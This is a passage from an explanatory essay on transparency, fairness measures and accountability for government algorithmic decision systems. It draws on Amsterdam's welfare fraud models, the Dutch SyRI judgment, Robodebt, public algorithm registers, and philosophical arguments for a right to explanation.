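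But the results existed, and city data scientists published some of them in a series of blog posts, the last of which is the City of Amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*. They had compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. When sex was an input, the model made more mistakes about addresses where only men lived, so they removed that input. They also reported which characteristics they could not test, including religion and ethnicity, because the city had no data on them. The register included none of this, and the omission can't be blamed on the difficulty of testing.

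The welfare office could write an entry in the same style, truthfully saying that it had tested the fraud model for bias, trained its caseworkers and set up an objection procedure. These statements would be true whether honest people in both groups ran the same risk or those in one group ran 50 times the risk of those in the other.

### Why model cards and design publicity are too narrow

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a more informative format, the model card, which developers publish alongside a model. It covers the model's intended use, its training and test data, ethical considerations and, most importantly here, its measured performance for different groups of people.

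A good card for the fraud model would give the wrong-flag rates of 2% and 6%. A card that gave only overall accuracy would be close to useless, because a model that never flagged anyone would score higher. That model would classify 98% of the 20,000 claimants correctly, while the fraud model, with 588 wrong flags, can classify at most 97.06% correctly.

Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò supplied a philosophical basis for similar disclosures in 2021. They used Rawls's idea that a procedure is just if it gets the right result often enough, and added that an individual decision is justified if it comes from consistently applying such a procedure. Their framework, design publicity, asks for four kinds of transparency:

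- Value transparency covers the goals and norms behind the design, such as reducing fraud.
- Translation transparency covers how developers turned a goal into something a computer can measure. For the fraud model, they would have to say what counted as fraud in the past cases.
- Performance transparency covers how the developers tested the system against its goal, and what they found.
- Consistency transparency requires evidence that the system always applies the same rules.

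Buijsman accepts most of this but thinks both formats leave out too much. Neither covers what human decision-makers do with the output, whether people can contest it, or how the procedure treats the people subject to it. In the fraud case, both would report the gap of 3 to 1 and leave out the gap of 5 to 1. Caseworkers cleared half of the wrongly flagged people in group A but only one in six in group B, yet the council would probably assume that they made the system safer for everyone. The council also wouldn't learn about the 98 objections.

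A defender of design publicity could reply that its four kinds of transparency could also apply to the whole welfare office. Buijsman largely agrees. He finds no principled reason why the framework must exclude values such as privacy, although its examples concentrate on accuracy and fairness, and he describes his own proposal as an extension of it.

### The five items

His proposal asks an organisation to disclose five things. Filled in for the fraud model, they might look like this.

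| What to disclose | The city's fraud model |
|---|---|
| The values identified for the whole system | Preventing fraud, fairness, contestability, voice and privacy |
| What each value means here | Fairness means that honest people in both groups run the same risk of a wrongful accusation. Contestability means that wrongly accused people can have the mistake corrected with little harm to themselves. |
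| Measurable requirements | Neither group's rate of wrongful accusation may be more than 1.25 times the other's. The city must also count how many wrongly accused people object, and how many succeed. |
| Performance on these measures, and how it holds up over time | The model wrongly flags 2% of group A and 6% of group B. After review the city wrongly accuses 1% and 5%. Of 392 wrongly accused people, 98 object and 49 succeed. The city repeats these measurements every year. |
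| Conflicts between values, and the choices made | A higher cut-off would spare some honest people but miss more fraud. Testing for ethnic bias requires data that the city would otherwise not collect, for reasons of privacy. |

Amsterdam's data scientists used the limit of 1.25 for the holiday-rental model. The fraud model exceeds it with a ratio of 3, and caseworkers make the result worse. Contestability also looks poor, because only one in eight of the people the city wrongly accused objected successfully, even though half of those who objected succeeded.

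The second and third items show how the city turned a word like "fairness" into a number, so a reader can dispute that step. The fourth makes Buijsman's proposal more than a description of good intentions, and it needs repeating because a system's effects can change. He cites a simulation by Lydia Liu and colleagues in which a lender approved equal shares of applicants from a richer and a poorer group. The lending was fair by that measure, but more people in the poorer group received loans they could not repay, and the gap in wealth between the groups could grow.

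The fifth item leaves the council to decide where to set the cut-off. That depends on how many wrongful accusations people will tolerate to catch one more fraudster, which the data can't settle. Buijsman adds that an organisation that finds the list hard to fill in may not have considered its values.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tried something close to this with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which needed investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes how the city consulted experts and welfare recipients, left out facts such as nationality and gender, and chose a type of model that people can follow. The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations.

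Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal distribution of wrongful investigations, measured by the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that in the first test, on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Most of this bias disappeared after the developers changed how much weight each group's past cases had in the training data.

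In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. In November 2023 the responsible official stopped the pilot. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

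If the city had published only the results from before the pilot, people would have had good reason to approve a model that then failed. The case strongly supports measuring performance again once a system is in use. It is weaker evidence for the benefits of public disclosure, because the city itself found the problem and ended the project. Outsiders learned the details through a public records request.

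The case also shows why disclosed results should cover the people in a system as well as the AI. The city tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. After dropping the model, it went back to relying on the caseworkers. Guo and Geiger quote a former Smart Check data scientist who found this hard to accept, since the old process had biases of its own. A disclosure standard that applied only to AI would leave those biases undisclosed.

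The public register is also out of date. In *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, the city still claims that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process did and is better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot. The entry lists the model as "Out of use" but includes none of the pilot's results.

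### Who chooses the values

If the city draws up its own list of values, it can leave out the ones it would do badly on. Buijsman suggests starting with legal requirements and the seven principles of the European Commission's expert group, then adding values that matter in the particular setting. He expects journalists and auditors to notice what is missing.

They can do that only if they know what to look for. Amsterdam did not test whether Smart Check treated parents differently. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. The city's list of tested groups could not have shown this, but it did show that parenthood was missing.

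People choosing a system's values can also take for granted that the system should exist. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to exclude age. Then in March 2022 the council called for the project to end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that a better fairness score would not have addressed.

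Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* that audits depend too heavily on technical specialists, who may miss problems that arise only in use. They want a wider range of people to negotiate conflicts between values, such as privacy and explainability. Consulting people may not settle these questions, however. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), a participant from the lending platform Kiva compared deciding what is fair on lenders' behalf to "playing God", and preferred to give lenders the tools to choose for themselves.

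Welfare claimants have no such choice, so somebody has to decide for them. The best defence of Buijsman's list is that it makes the decision visible and leaves the final word to elected politicians. The city could strengthen the list by recording whom it consulted, what they objected to and why it went ahead. In Amsterdam, the list would then have included the Participation Council's objection alongside the bias tests. City councillors, who first heard of the project in the month it launched, would have had the objection earlier.

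### Whether voice can be measured

Voice is harder to measure than wrong flags. When 98 of 392 wrongly accused people object, the other 294 may not have known they could, may have been too frightened, or may have thought it was pointless. Surveys asking claimants whether they felt heard may also reflect whether they liked the outcome. In Martin and Waldman's study, a bad outcome lowered ratings of legitimacy by 44 points, so a city that wrongly paid everyone might do very well in such a survey.

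A city might also improve its ratings with a comment box that nobody reads. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought an outcome was fairer if they could express an opinion, even after the decision was final. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that explanations may not give people a voice either, unless they come with a way to contest the decision.

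Buijsman treats voice as another value, closely tied to contestability, and expects an organisation's benevolence to show in the values it lists and the way it handles conflicts. The expectation about benevolence is optimistic, because a claimant whose letters go unanswered is unlikely to infer goodwill from a table on the city's website.

For voice, however, the city can report measures that do not depend on anyone's feelings: how many claimants it contacted before deciding, how many replied, how long it took to answer them, and how often a reply changed the decision. None of these would make a good target by itself. About four-fifths of the groups in the food experiment changed nothing and still thought the result fairer, so a low rate of changed decisions need not mean that nobody listened. Together, though, the measures would show if comments never affected anything.

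### Whether to believe the scores

The fraud example contains information that a real city would not have. The city would have records of 98 objections and 49 reversals, but would not know that the remaining 343 people were honest. If it counted only successful objections, it could report 49 wrongful accusations instead of 392, and might sincerely believe that figure. Making it harder to object would also make the city look better.

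To estimate the real number, someone has to reinvestigate a random sample of cases, including people the model did not flag. Amsterdam did part of this before its pilot by having experts re-examine the applications Smart Check had selected, with no consequences for the applicants. The results still depended on human judgement, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

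Honest testers can also reach very different scores for the same model, depending on which cases they use. The City of Amsterdam team first tested its holiday-rental model on the most recent cases, because the model would be scoring new ones. On average, the ratio between different groups' rates of wrongful suspicion was 0.40 away from the ratio that would mean no bias. When the team mixed old and new cases at random, the distance fell to 0.16. The team had reason to prefer the second test, since all the recent cases had begun with a report from a resident while the city had temporarily stopped finding cases in other ways. But a team that wanted a good score could have published only the 0.16.

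Descriptions of process are at least as hard to trust as numbers, and someone else can try to reproduce a number. Lighthouse Reports shows how this can work without releasing personal data. The journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its own records and sent back totals. The journalists acknowledge that the city could in theory have made up the numbers. They saw no sign of that, but the city could not fully reproduce its own results when it reran parts of its analysis. An independent auditor with direct access to the records would remove most of this doubt.

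### When fairness measures conflict

Even when its figures are accurate, an organisation can choose which ones to disclose. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for Smart Check before the correction, and which group the model treated worse depends on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
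| Share of the group that it wrongly flags | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged people with nothing to investigate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. By the last, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The conflict comes from the different shares of applications in each group that deserved investigation. Let *p* be that share, *f* the false positive rate, and *t* the share of deserving cases that the model finds. Then

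$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+tp}$$

The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 0.47 for Dutch applicants and 0.60 for the others. If a model had an *f* of 0.30 and a *t* of 0.50 for both groups, its false discovery rate would be about 40% for Dutch applicants and 29% for the others. As long as *p* differs, a model that makes mistakes and finds some real cases cannot have equal values of *f*, *t* and the false discovery rate in both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2016.

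An organisation can therefore look for a measure on which it does well. The welfare office could announce that its model wrongly flags the same number of people in groups A and B, 294 in each. It could add that caseworkers remove a third of all wrong flags, and that the gap between the groups' rates is four percentage points both before and after review. These statements are all true, but none shows that the ratio between the groups' rates rises from 3 to 5 after review.

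Buijsman's third and fifth items offer some protection, because the city has to name its measure and explain the choice. Amsterdam explained that it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, and that it thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. People can dispute that reasoning because the city disclosed it. The protection would be stronger if the city had to choose its measure before seeing the results, and publish the underlying counts for each group at each stage so that anyone could calculate the measures it didn't choose. Counts for very small groups might identify individuals, so the city would have to show those to an auditor in confidence.

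## What the public is owed for the sake of accountability and legitimacy

If the city publishes its counts for each group, anyone can work out that it wrongly accuses honest people in group B five times as often as those in group A. But the welfare office could still go on using the model for years. People who want transparency for the sake of accountability want somebody to be able to make the office answer for the figures.

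### What accountability adds to disclosure

Politicians and scholars often use "accountability" loosely, for anything from openness to good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

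In the case of the fraud model, the actor is the welfare office and the most obvious forum is the city council. The office reports its error rates and says who approved the cut-off. Councillors can then ask why caseworkers' reviews widen the gap between the groups. If the answer is poor, the council can change the cut-off or end the project. Councillors get information mainly at the start, when the office gives its account, but they also need enough of it to notice what the account leaves out.

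Bovens argues that open government is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information released to everyone may not be scrutinized by any particular forum. If the actor faces no possible consequences, it is only providing information. The consequences can be informal or come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman often cannot punish an agency but can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister.

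Participation also differs from accountability, because it comes before the decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise on the Smart Check welfare model but had no power to stop it. The city had consulted welfare recipients, but by Bovens's definition this did not make it accountable to them.

### Why the whole community has a claim

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022) that a welfare office owes accountability even to people who have never claimed a benefit. Bovens describes accountability but does not show this. Lazar uses "explanation" broadly, to mean information that lets people understand how and why a decision was made, including who authorised it and which rules and data it rests on. His argument has four premises.

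1. Organisations that use AI to make decisions about people exercise power over them. They can shape those people's prospects, options or attitudes, and the people cannot do the same in return.
2. Good results are not normally enough to make power acceptable. Its holders must also use it legitimately, within limits and under consistent rules that people can contest. And they must have the authority to use it, which comes from the community's authorisation.
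3. Power is legitimate and authorised only if the people who authorise it are able to find out that it is. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
4. When the powerful rely on computational systems, people can find this out only if the powerful can explain how those systems reach decisions.

People who govern with AI therefore owe the political community explanations. It is hard to deny that a welfare office exercises power, and Lazar adds that AI can concentrate power in new places. The head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different measure of fairness. Previously, that required going through legislatures or courts.

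Most of the dispute is likely to be about the publicity requirement. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random, using a secret system that keeps no record. The next day a constable orders someone to pick up litter but cannot prove the appointment. The person has no reason to obey, and bystanders have no reason to keep out of it. The town failed to give the constable authority because it made the appointment in secret. Lazar also compares authorisation to consent, which people cannot properly give without knowing what they are agreeing to.

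Part of the defence is the bolder claim that people who cannot tell whether officials treat them as equals are not equals. This seems too strong, since a secret procedure might treat everyone alike. Lazar replies that how people understand their social relations is part of what those relations are. But the case for disclosure doesn't need the bolder claim. Even if secret power is sometimes legitimate, citizens who can't check it can't correct it when it is illegitimate.

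Lazar thinks these explanations are owed primarily to the community, because its equality and its authorisation are at stake. The city therefore does not have to explain all 20,000 scores unprompted, provided it can explain decisions when asked, and an account of the system as a whole will often be enough. That account should make sense to a reasonably competent citizen and cover the rules the model applies, whether its data are proper evidence, whether small changes to a file would reverse the result, and who made which choices. A flagged claimant may also be owed reasons on other grounds.

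Lazar illustrates what such an account can reveal with Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of benefit recipients repayment demands. A class action showed that the system relied on income averaging, a rule the government had no right to apply. People could see this fault without understanding a complicated model.

### Which justifications the public should accept

Even if the city explains its system fully, a claimant may still reject the explanation. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks whose standards should then apply.

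Any AI system used to make decisions about people has assumptions built into it. A bank that refuses a loan because of a score, for example, assumes that correlations in past data are good enough grounds, and that it may fairly judge an applicant by how other people behaved. To justify the refusal, the bank has to defend these assumptions, and reasonable people disagree about them. Always applying the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, while always applying the applicant's would let one person with unusual views reject even an accurate and fair system.

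Binns's solution is public reason, the idea, developed by John Rawls and others, that rules imposed on everyone must be justified by principles all reasonable people could accept. Binns borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing atheists even if the Pope had direct access to God's will. Similarly, a scoring model that learned religious prejudice from landlords' records cannot justify refusing a tenant if the prejudice itself could not. The test also applies to complaints, so a tenant who used to benefit from the prejudice has no good objection when a fairer model removes the advantage.

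Binns argues that a further test is not redundant, even though democratic laws already regulate these systems. Legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and a breach of discrimination law may come to light only when an organisation has to account for its model. Binns also answers the objection that some models are too opaque to justify, pointing out that an organisation can still defend the goals it set. If all it can say is that a neural network produced the result, people may decide that the justification fails by default.

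Public reason is more useful for ruling out bad reasons than for choosing between good ones. Everyone can accept that the city should catch fraud and spare honest people, but these aims conflict when someone sets the cut-off. Binns deliberately does not specify exactly which principles people share. The city can therefore use the test to decide what kind of reasons to publish, but elected councillors still have to choose the cut-off.

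### Companies, busy citizens and representatives

Some critics accept such duties for governments but deny that private companies govern anyone. Lazar replies that most companies only have the community's permission to trade, but some act on its behalf, as public authorities do, and do things that a public authority could otherwise do. For example, governments have left much of the enforcement of online copyright to platforms. Because platforms risk liability if they fail to remove pirated material, they predictably remove too much. Lazar thinks these companies are rewriting copyright law without authority and owe much the same account as a public body would.

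Lazar gives little weight to users' consent to the companies' terms, which the companies might cite in their defense, because opting out of digital life is too difficult to be a reasonable alternative. The data that one user shares can also reveal things about people who never agreed to anything.

The argument weakens as a company's role gets closer to ordinary business. Lazar concedes that a firm acting only with the community's permission may not have to meet the full standards of procedural legitimacy. The software company in the fraud case can't rely much on this concession, because its model helps the city perform a public duty. Lazar wants an audit trail that links each decision to someone with democratic authority. The trail would have to include the company's own choices, such as which past cases it counted as fraud.

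Another objection is that hardly any citizens will read what the city publishes. Lazar requires only that they could find out what they need to know, which is a reasonable account of what the city owes them. But a right that nobody uses won't change how the city treats people, so somebody has to do the reading for them.

Lazar accepts informing only the public's representatives when openness would defeat a system's purpose. For example, an army should explain its use of AI to the civilians who oversee it, but in a secure setting so that the enemy does not learn of it. De Laat (2018) goes further in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, concluding that full transparency is feasible only for oversight bodies and that extending it to the public is normally inadvisable.

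Representatives can satisfy the publicity requirement only if the public can tell that they are independent and have actually examined the system. Otherwise citizens just have to trust two bodies instead of one. In 2020, a Dutch court considered a system with almost none of these safeguards.

### Two Dutch systems for finding fraud

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, accountability failed at the first stage. Tax officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs, so they could not justify its results. The authorities' decisions ruined families, and secrecy made it much harder for parents, and anyone who might have helped them, to show that the accusations followed a pattern. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, long after the damage had begun.

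SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a separate instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court's judgment on SyRI, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), describes how it worked. Public bodies combined their files, drawing on up to 17 categories of data. A risk model assigned points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for rarer indicators. If the total passed a preset cut-off, analysts reviewed the case, and the minister could issue a report naming the person as worth investigating.

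Civil society groups and two writers challenged the legislation, and a trade union joined them. The State told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare existing records, while the claimants suspected that it used deep learning. The court could not tell who was right because the State would not disclose the model, arguing that citizens might adapt their behaviour to it. For the purposes of the case, the judges assumed that what ministers had told parliament was true.

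| What the State withheld | Who lacked it | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| The risk model and its indicators | The public, people named in reports, and the court | Whether the grounds for suspicion were sound, and whether they reflected bias |
| How officials had validated the model | The court | Whether the indicators pointed to fraud, as the State maintained |
| Which data a project had used | The people whose data it used | Whether the State had correct grounds for using them |
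| The existence of a risk report | The person named, unless they asked or an investigation followed | Whether they had anything to defend themselves against |

The court accepted that fighting fraud was a compelling aim but held that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It said people must reasonably be able to track their personal data, and it found it hard to see how someone could contest a risk report without knowing how the model worked. It was also concerned about people whose data SyRI had processed but whom it had not flagged, because they could not know whether the State had used their data properly.

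The judges also wanted to check for themselves the steps of the decision tree, how the indicators had been validated, and the protection against discrimination. The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, so the model might have linked fraud to poverty or a migration background. The court found that nobody could assess whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate, and it held that uncertainty against the State without finding that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

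The judgment left room for confidential review in place of full publication. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of other legal safeguards that could make up for it. But SyRI had no comprehensive, independent review before each project. The steering group that advised on projects consisted of bodies with an interest in fighting fraud, and its advice was not binding.

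The case partly supports Lazar's argument. The claimants challenged the system as a whole, and the court examined it without requiring a wrongly accused person to come forward. But the judges relied on individuals' right to private life rather than the community's right to supervise those who govern it.

### When people can see a system but not control it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that calls for transparency often assume that observing a system leads people to understand it, and that understanding it lets them govern it. They list ten limitations of this ideal, including several reasons why one of these steps may not lead to the next.

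People who can observe a system may still not understand it. Google's engineers had full access to a photo application that labelled Black people as gorillas, yet they could not say precisely where the problem arose. An organisation can also release so many records that nobody finds the important ones, or change its system after outsiders have examined it. Even people who understand a problem may have no power to fix it. Companies that trade in personal data have so far withstood demands for openness, and when corruption continues after exposure, the public may become more cynical.

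Ananny and Crawford, like Buijsman, recommend looking at the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of only inside the model. Their criticism undermines the view that disclosure is accountability, but Bovens does not hold that view. It also does not show that forums can do their job without information. The SyRI judges had the power to strike down the legislation but could not work out what kind of system it authorised.

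Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, identify a "critical audience" as the missing element, meaning people with the skill and motivation to examine what an organisation discloses. They draw on fieldwork in government and industry. The British government let anyone inspect its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that openness had made people less inclined to dispute the results. This is the developers' impression, not a measured effect, but it suggests that a city could gain trust by publishing a model that nobody has checked.

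Expert reviewers have limits too. A developer of Pensim2, another British government model, did not know how colleagues had derived some of its parameters. The US Congressional Budget Office carried out one outside review. It was well qualified because it used the same type of model, but Kemper and Kolkman note that this also made it unlikely to question whether that type was a good choice.

A useful audience therefore needs time, expertise, some distance from the system, and access to someone with power. In the SyRI case, civil society groups brought the challenge and the court had the power to act on it. A city can arrange part of this in advance. It could have an independent auditor check the error rates every year, and require the council to vote on the model's future whenever one group's rate of wrongful accusation exceeds 1.25 times the other's.

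### How much public registers cover

Public registers are supposed to give such audiences a place to start. In the Dutch national register, public bodies describe the algorithms they use. NL Digital Government, a government website, presents registration as one way to reduce risks such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common format for describing their tools.

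According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), the Dutch register held 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026. That was 40% more descriptions than in July 2025, when it had 1,034 descriptions and 471 organisations.

Participation among Dutch municipalities is uneven. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, complained in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025) that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and called for registration to become mandatory for government bodies. By June 2026, about half or more of the 342 municipalities had at least one entry. Amsterdam had 69, Utrecht 45 and Eindhoven 6, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published none. These numbers don't show whether Eindhoven uses fewer algorithms than Utrecht or just registers fewer of them.

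Measuring a register's coverage requires counting the systems missing from it. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this for central government in October 2024. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) reports that 70 organisations told the auditors about 433 AI systems they were using or had used, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the register. Not all of the systems had to be registered, and 167 were still experimental. But even if every registered system were among the other 266, only about 8% of those would be registered. The register has grown since then, so coverage may be better today, but the growth alone does not show that.

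People can also disagree about what belongs on the list. *Netherlands* (2026), a study of Dutch administrative law, notes that no national statute defines automated administrative decisions, although many policy documents offer their own definitions.

Some entries leave out information that a forum would need. Amsterdam's holiday-rental entry lacks test results. One municipality's entry in the Algorithm Register classes a system for checking residents' online applications as "impactful" but leaves the impact assessment field blank, though the system was still in development and an assessment might have followed.

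It is harder to tell who reads the entries, because the dashboard's main figures count organisations and descriptions, not visitors. *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, by Waag, a Dutch organisation that works on technology and society, recommends the register to professionals who help clients affected by a municipal algorithm. They can look up the algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data sources and safeguards. Waag adds that this visibility matters only if citizens and the people helping them know how to use it. An adviser could learn from a good entry that a model exists and which law the city relies on, and then ask the city for the client's own data. The adviser may never think to ask for that data if the city has not registered the model.

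## What a person subject to a decision is owed for the sake of autonomy

An adviser who finds the fraud model in a public register can ask the city for her client's data. The client may also want to know which rule the city applied to her and why it has that rule. Lazar argues that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, which leaves open what they owe the client herself. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that individuals have their own right to an explanation, because they cannot look after their interests in a powerful institution without knowing how it works.

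One of Vredenburgh's examples comes from Washington, D.C., where only 8% of eighth graders performed at grade level in maths. In 2009 the city introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and helped officials decide whom to dismiss. Mathematica Policy Research developed the model, which was complex and proprietary. Vredenburgh, drawing on a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, reports that teachers could find nobody to explain why the city had fired them. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

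### The argument in five premises

Vredenburgh's argument runs as follows.

1. People have a right against a decision-maker if limiting the decision-maker's discretion is necessary to protect a weighty, widespread interest from a standing threat, and the cost is tolerable.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid.
3. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten this interest.
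4. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
5. A duty to provide explanations has a tolerable cost.

People subject to these institutions therefore have a right to explanation. The first premise comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. "Necessary" means that explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives would, and a burden is tolerable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement. The argument values explanations only as a way to protect the interest, so a critic can defeat it by finding a better protection or showing that explanations are too burdensome.

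Informed self-advocacy combines three abilities. Representation is the ability to put one's interests and values to the people who make the rules. Agency is the ability to learn the rules and plan accordingly. Accountability here means an individual's ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected, whereas Bovens defines it as a relationship with a forum. Agency depends partly on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a job if an error you can't correct could exclude you.

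These abilities matter especially in hierarchies, where some people make rules for others and can punish them for breaking them. Knowledge is also scattered, so the people at the top may not know how a rule affects those below. But hierarchies have benefits too, and Vredenburgh doesn't think every difference in power justifies the burden of providing explanations. She limits the right to institutions that people cannot realistically avoid because the institutions coerce them or control something as important as access to credit. The right therefore applies to some private companies. It also applies to the welfare office, since a claimant who dislikes its methods cannot apply to a different one.

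Vredenburgh illustrates the third premise with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of. He could not have avoided punishment by obeying the rules, and he cannot show that the court has made a mistake. The story involves no computers, but an office with complicated rules and unhelpful staff can be as opaque as a neural network. The second and third premises are hard to dispute, and most critics object to the last two.

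### What the city would have to tell claimants

Vredenburgh works out what an explanation should contain by considering what people need for each ability. Representation and accountability call for normative explanations, which state a rule and the main reasons in its favour. US government agencies give such explanations when they propose a new rule and invite comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. If it had only asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people would not have known what to consider, or even what the question meant.

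To exercise agency, people need causal explanations of how to get the result they want. These explanations combine the rules with facts about causes in the population as a whole, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay their loans. Vredenburgh adds that people should have free access to experts who can explain the rules and argue on their behalf.

| What it protects | What the city would provide |
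|---|---|
| Representation | The proposed rules for flagging people and stopping benefits, and the reasons for them, before the council approves the model |
| Agency | The rules on reporting changes, and the usual causes of overpayment, such as reporting a new income late |
| Accountability | The rule behind a decision to reclaim a benefit, the reasons for it, and why the city thinks it applies to this claimant |
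| All three | A free adviser who can explain the rules and help her object |

Most of this information is about the welfare office and would be the same for all 20,000 claimants. So the right to explanation, despite its name, covers both disclosing a system and explaining its outputs. The city could do much of what the right requires with one well-written document for all claimants, without explaining any individual's score.

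This separates Vredenburgh's view from much of computer science. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reports that counterfactual explanations have become the field's standard way to help people understand decisions about them. Telling the claimant that the decision would have been different if she hadn't moved house does not explain why moving should count against anyone, so it gives her little basis for contesting the decision.

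If the claimant's file records a move she never made, she will not discover the error by reading the city's general rules, however well the city explains them. She has to see which facts about her the city used. Vredenburgh's account can accommodate this, because under it the city should explain why a rule applies to a particular case, and it allows for more personal detail when more is at stake. But a city that adopted only the account's emphasis on general rules would miss this common kind of mistake.

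### Evidence without reasons

The fourth premise is that explanations do better than the alternatives, one of which is to give people evidence that something has gone wrong. Vredenburgh tests this premise with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

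Behm never got an explanation, but the friend's tip was enough for his father to act on, which suggests that evidence is enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have known that the score gave them grounds for complaint. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer was using it to judge her trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether credit scores measure trustworthiness at all. If the employer has to give its reasons, she can see what to challenge.

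The reply is convincing about people without expert help, but it supports giving them a free adviser at least as strongly as giving them an explanation. Behm's father was able to raise a complaint because he knew the law.

An explanation may also not be enough without evidence. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) draws on 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. People who learn that their risk score was 0.73 cannot verify it, test what would have happened with different data or produce evidence against it. Stewart identifies five ways in which attempts to contest a decision fail, and argues that most reforms address only opacity. This is consistent with Vredenburgh's view that the right to explanation is one of several rights that support each other. Someone who knows why the city refused a benefit still needs an appeals process to get the decision overturned. The city therefore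 cannot satisfy a claimant's interest in self-advocacy with explanations alone.

### How Robodebt turned benefits into debts

Vredenburgh's best evidence that general rules can help individuals is Robodebt, the Australian system that relied on income averaging. The benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the system spread their yearly income evenly across fortnights.

Someone who earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year and nothing for the other 13 has a yearly income of 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

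| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose the benefit is 600 dollars for a fortnight without income and 200 for a fortnight with an income of 1,000. (Both benefit amounts are invented.) She claims only while she is out of work and correctly receives 13 × 600 = 7,800 dollars. According to the averaged figures, she should have received 13 × 200 = 2,600. The system therefore calculates a debt of 5,200 dollars, although she owes nothing.

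Vredenburgh writes that the system divides by 24, but a year has 26 fortnights. This would add another error, making even someone with steady pay look about 8% better off. The main fault is the averaging, which particularly affected people with seasonal or insecure work.

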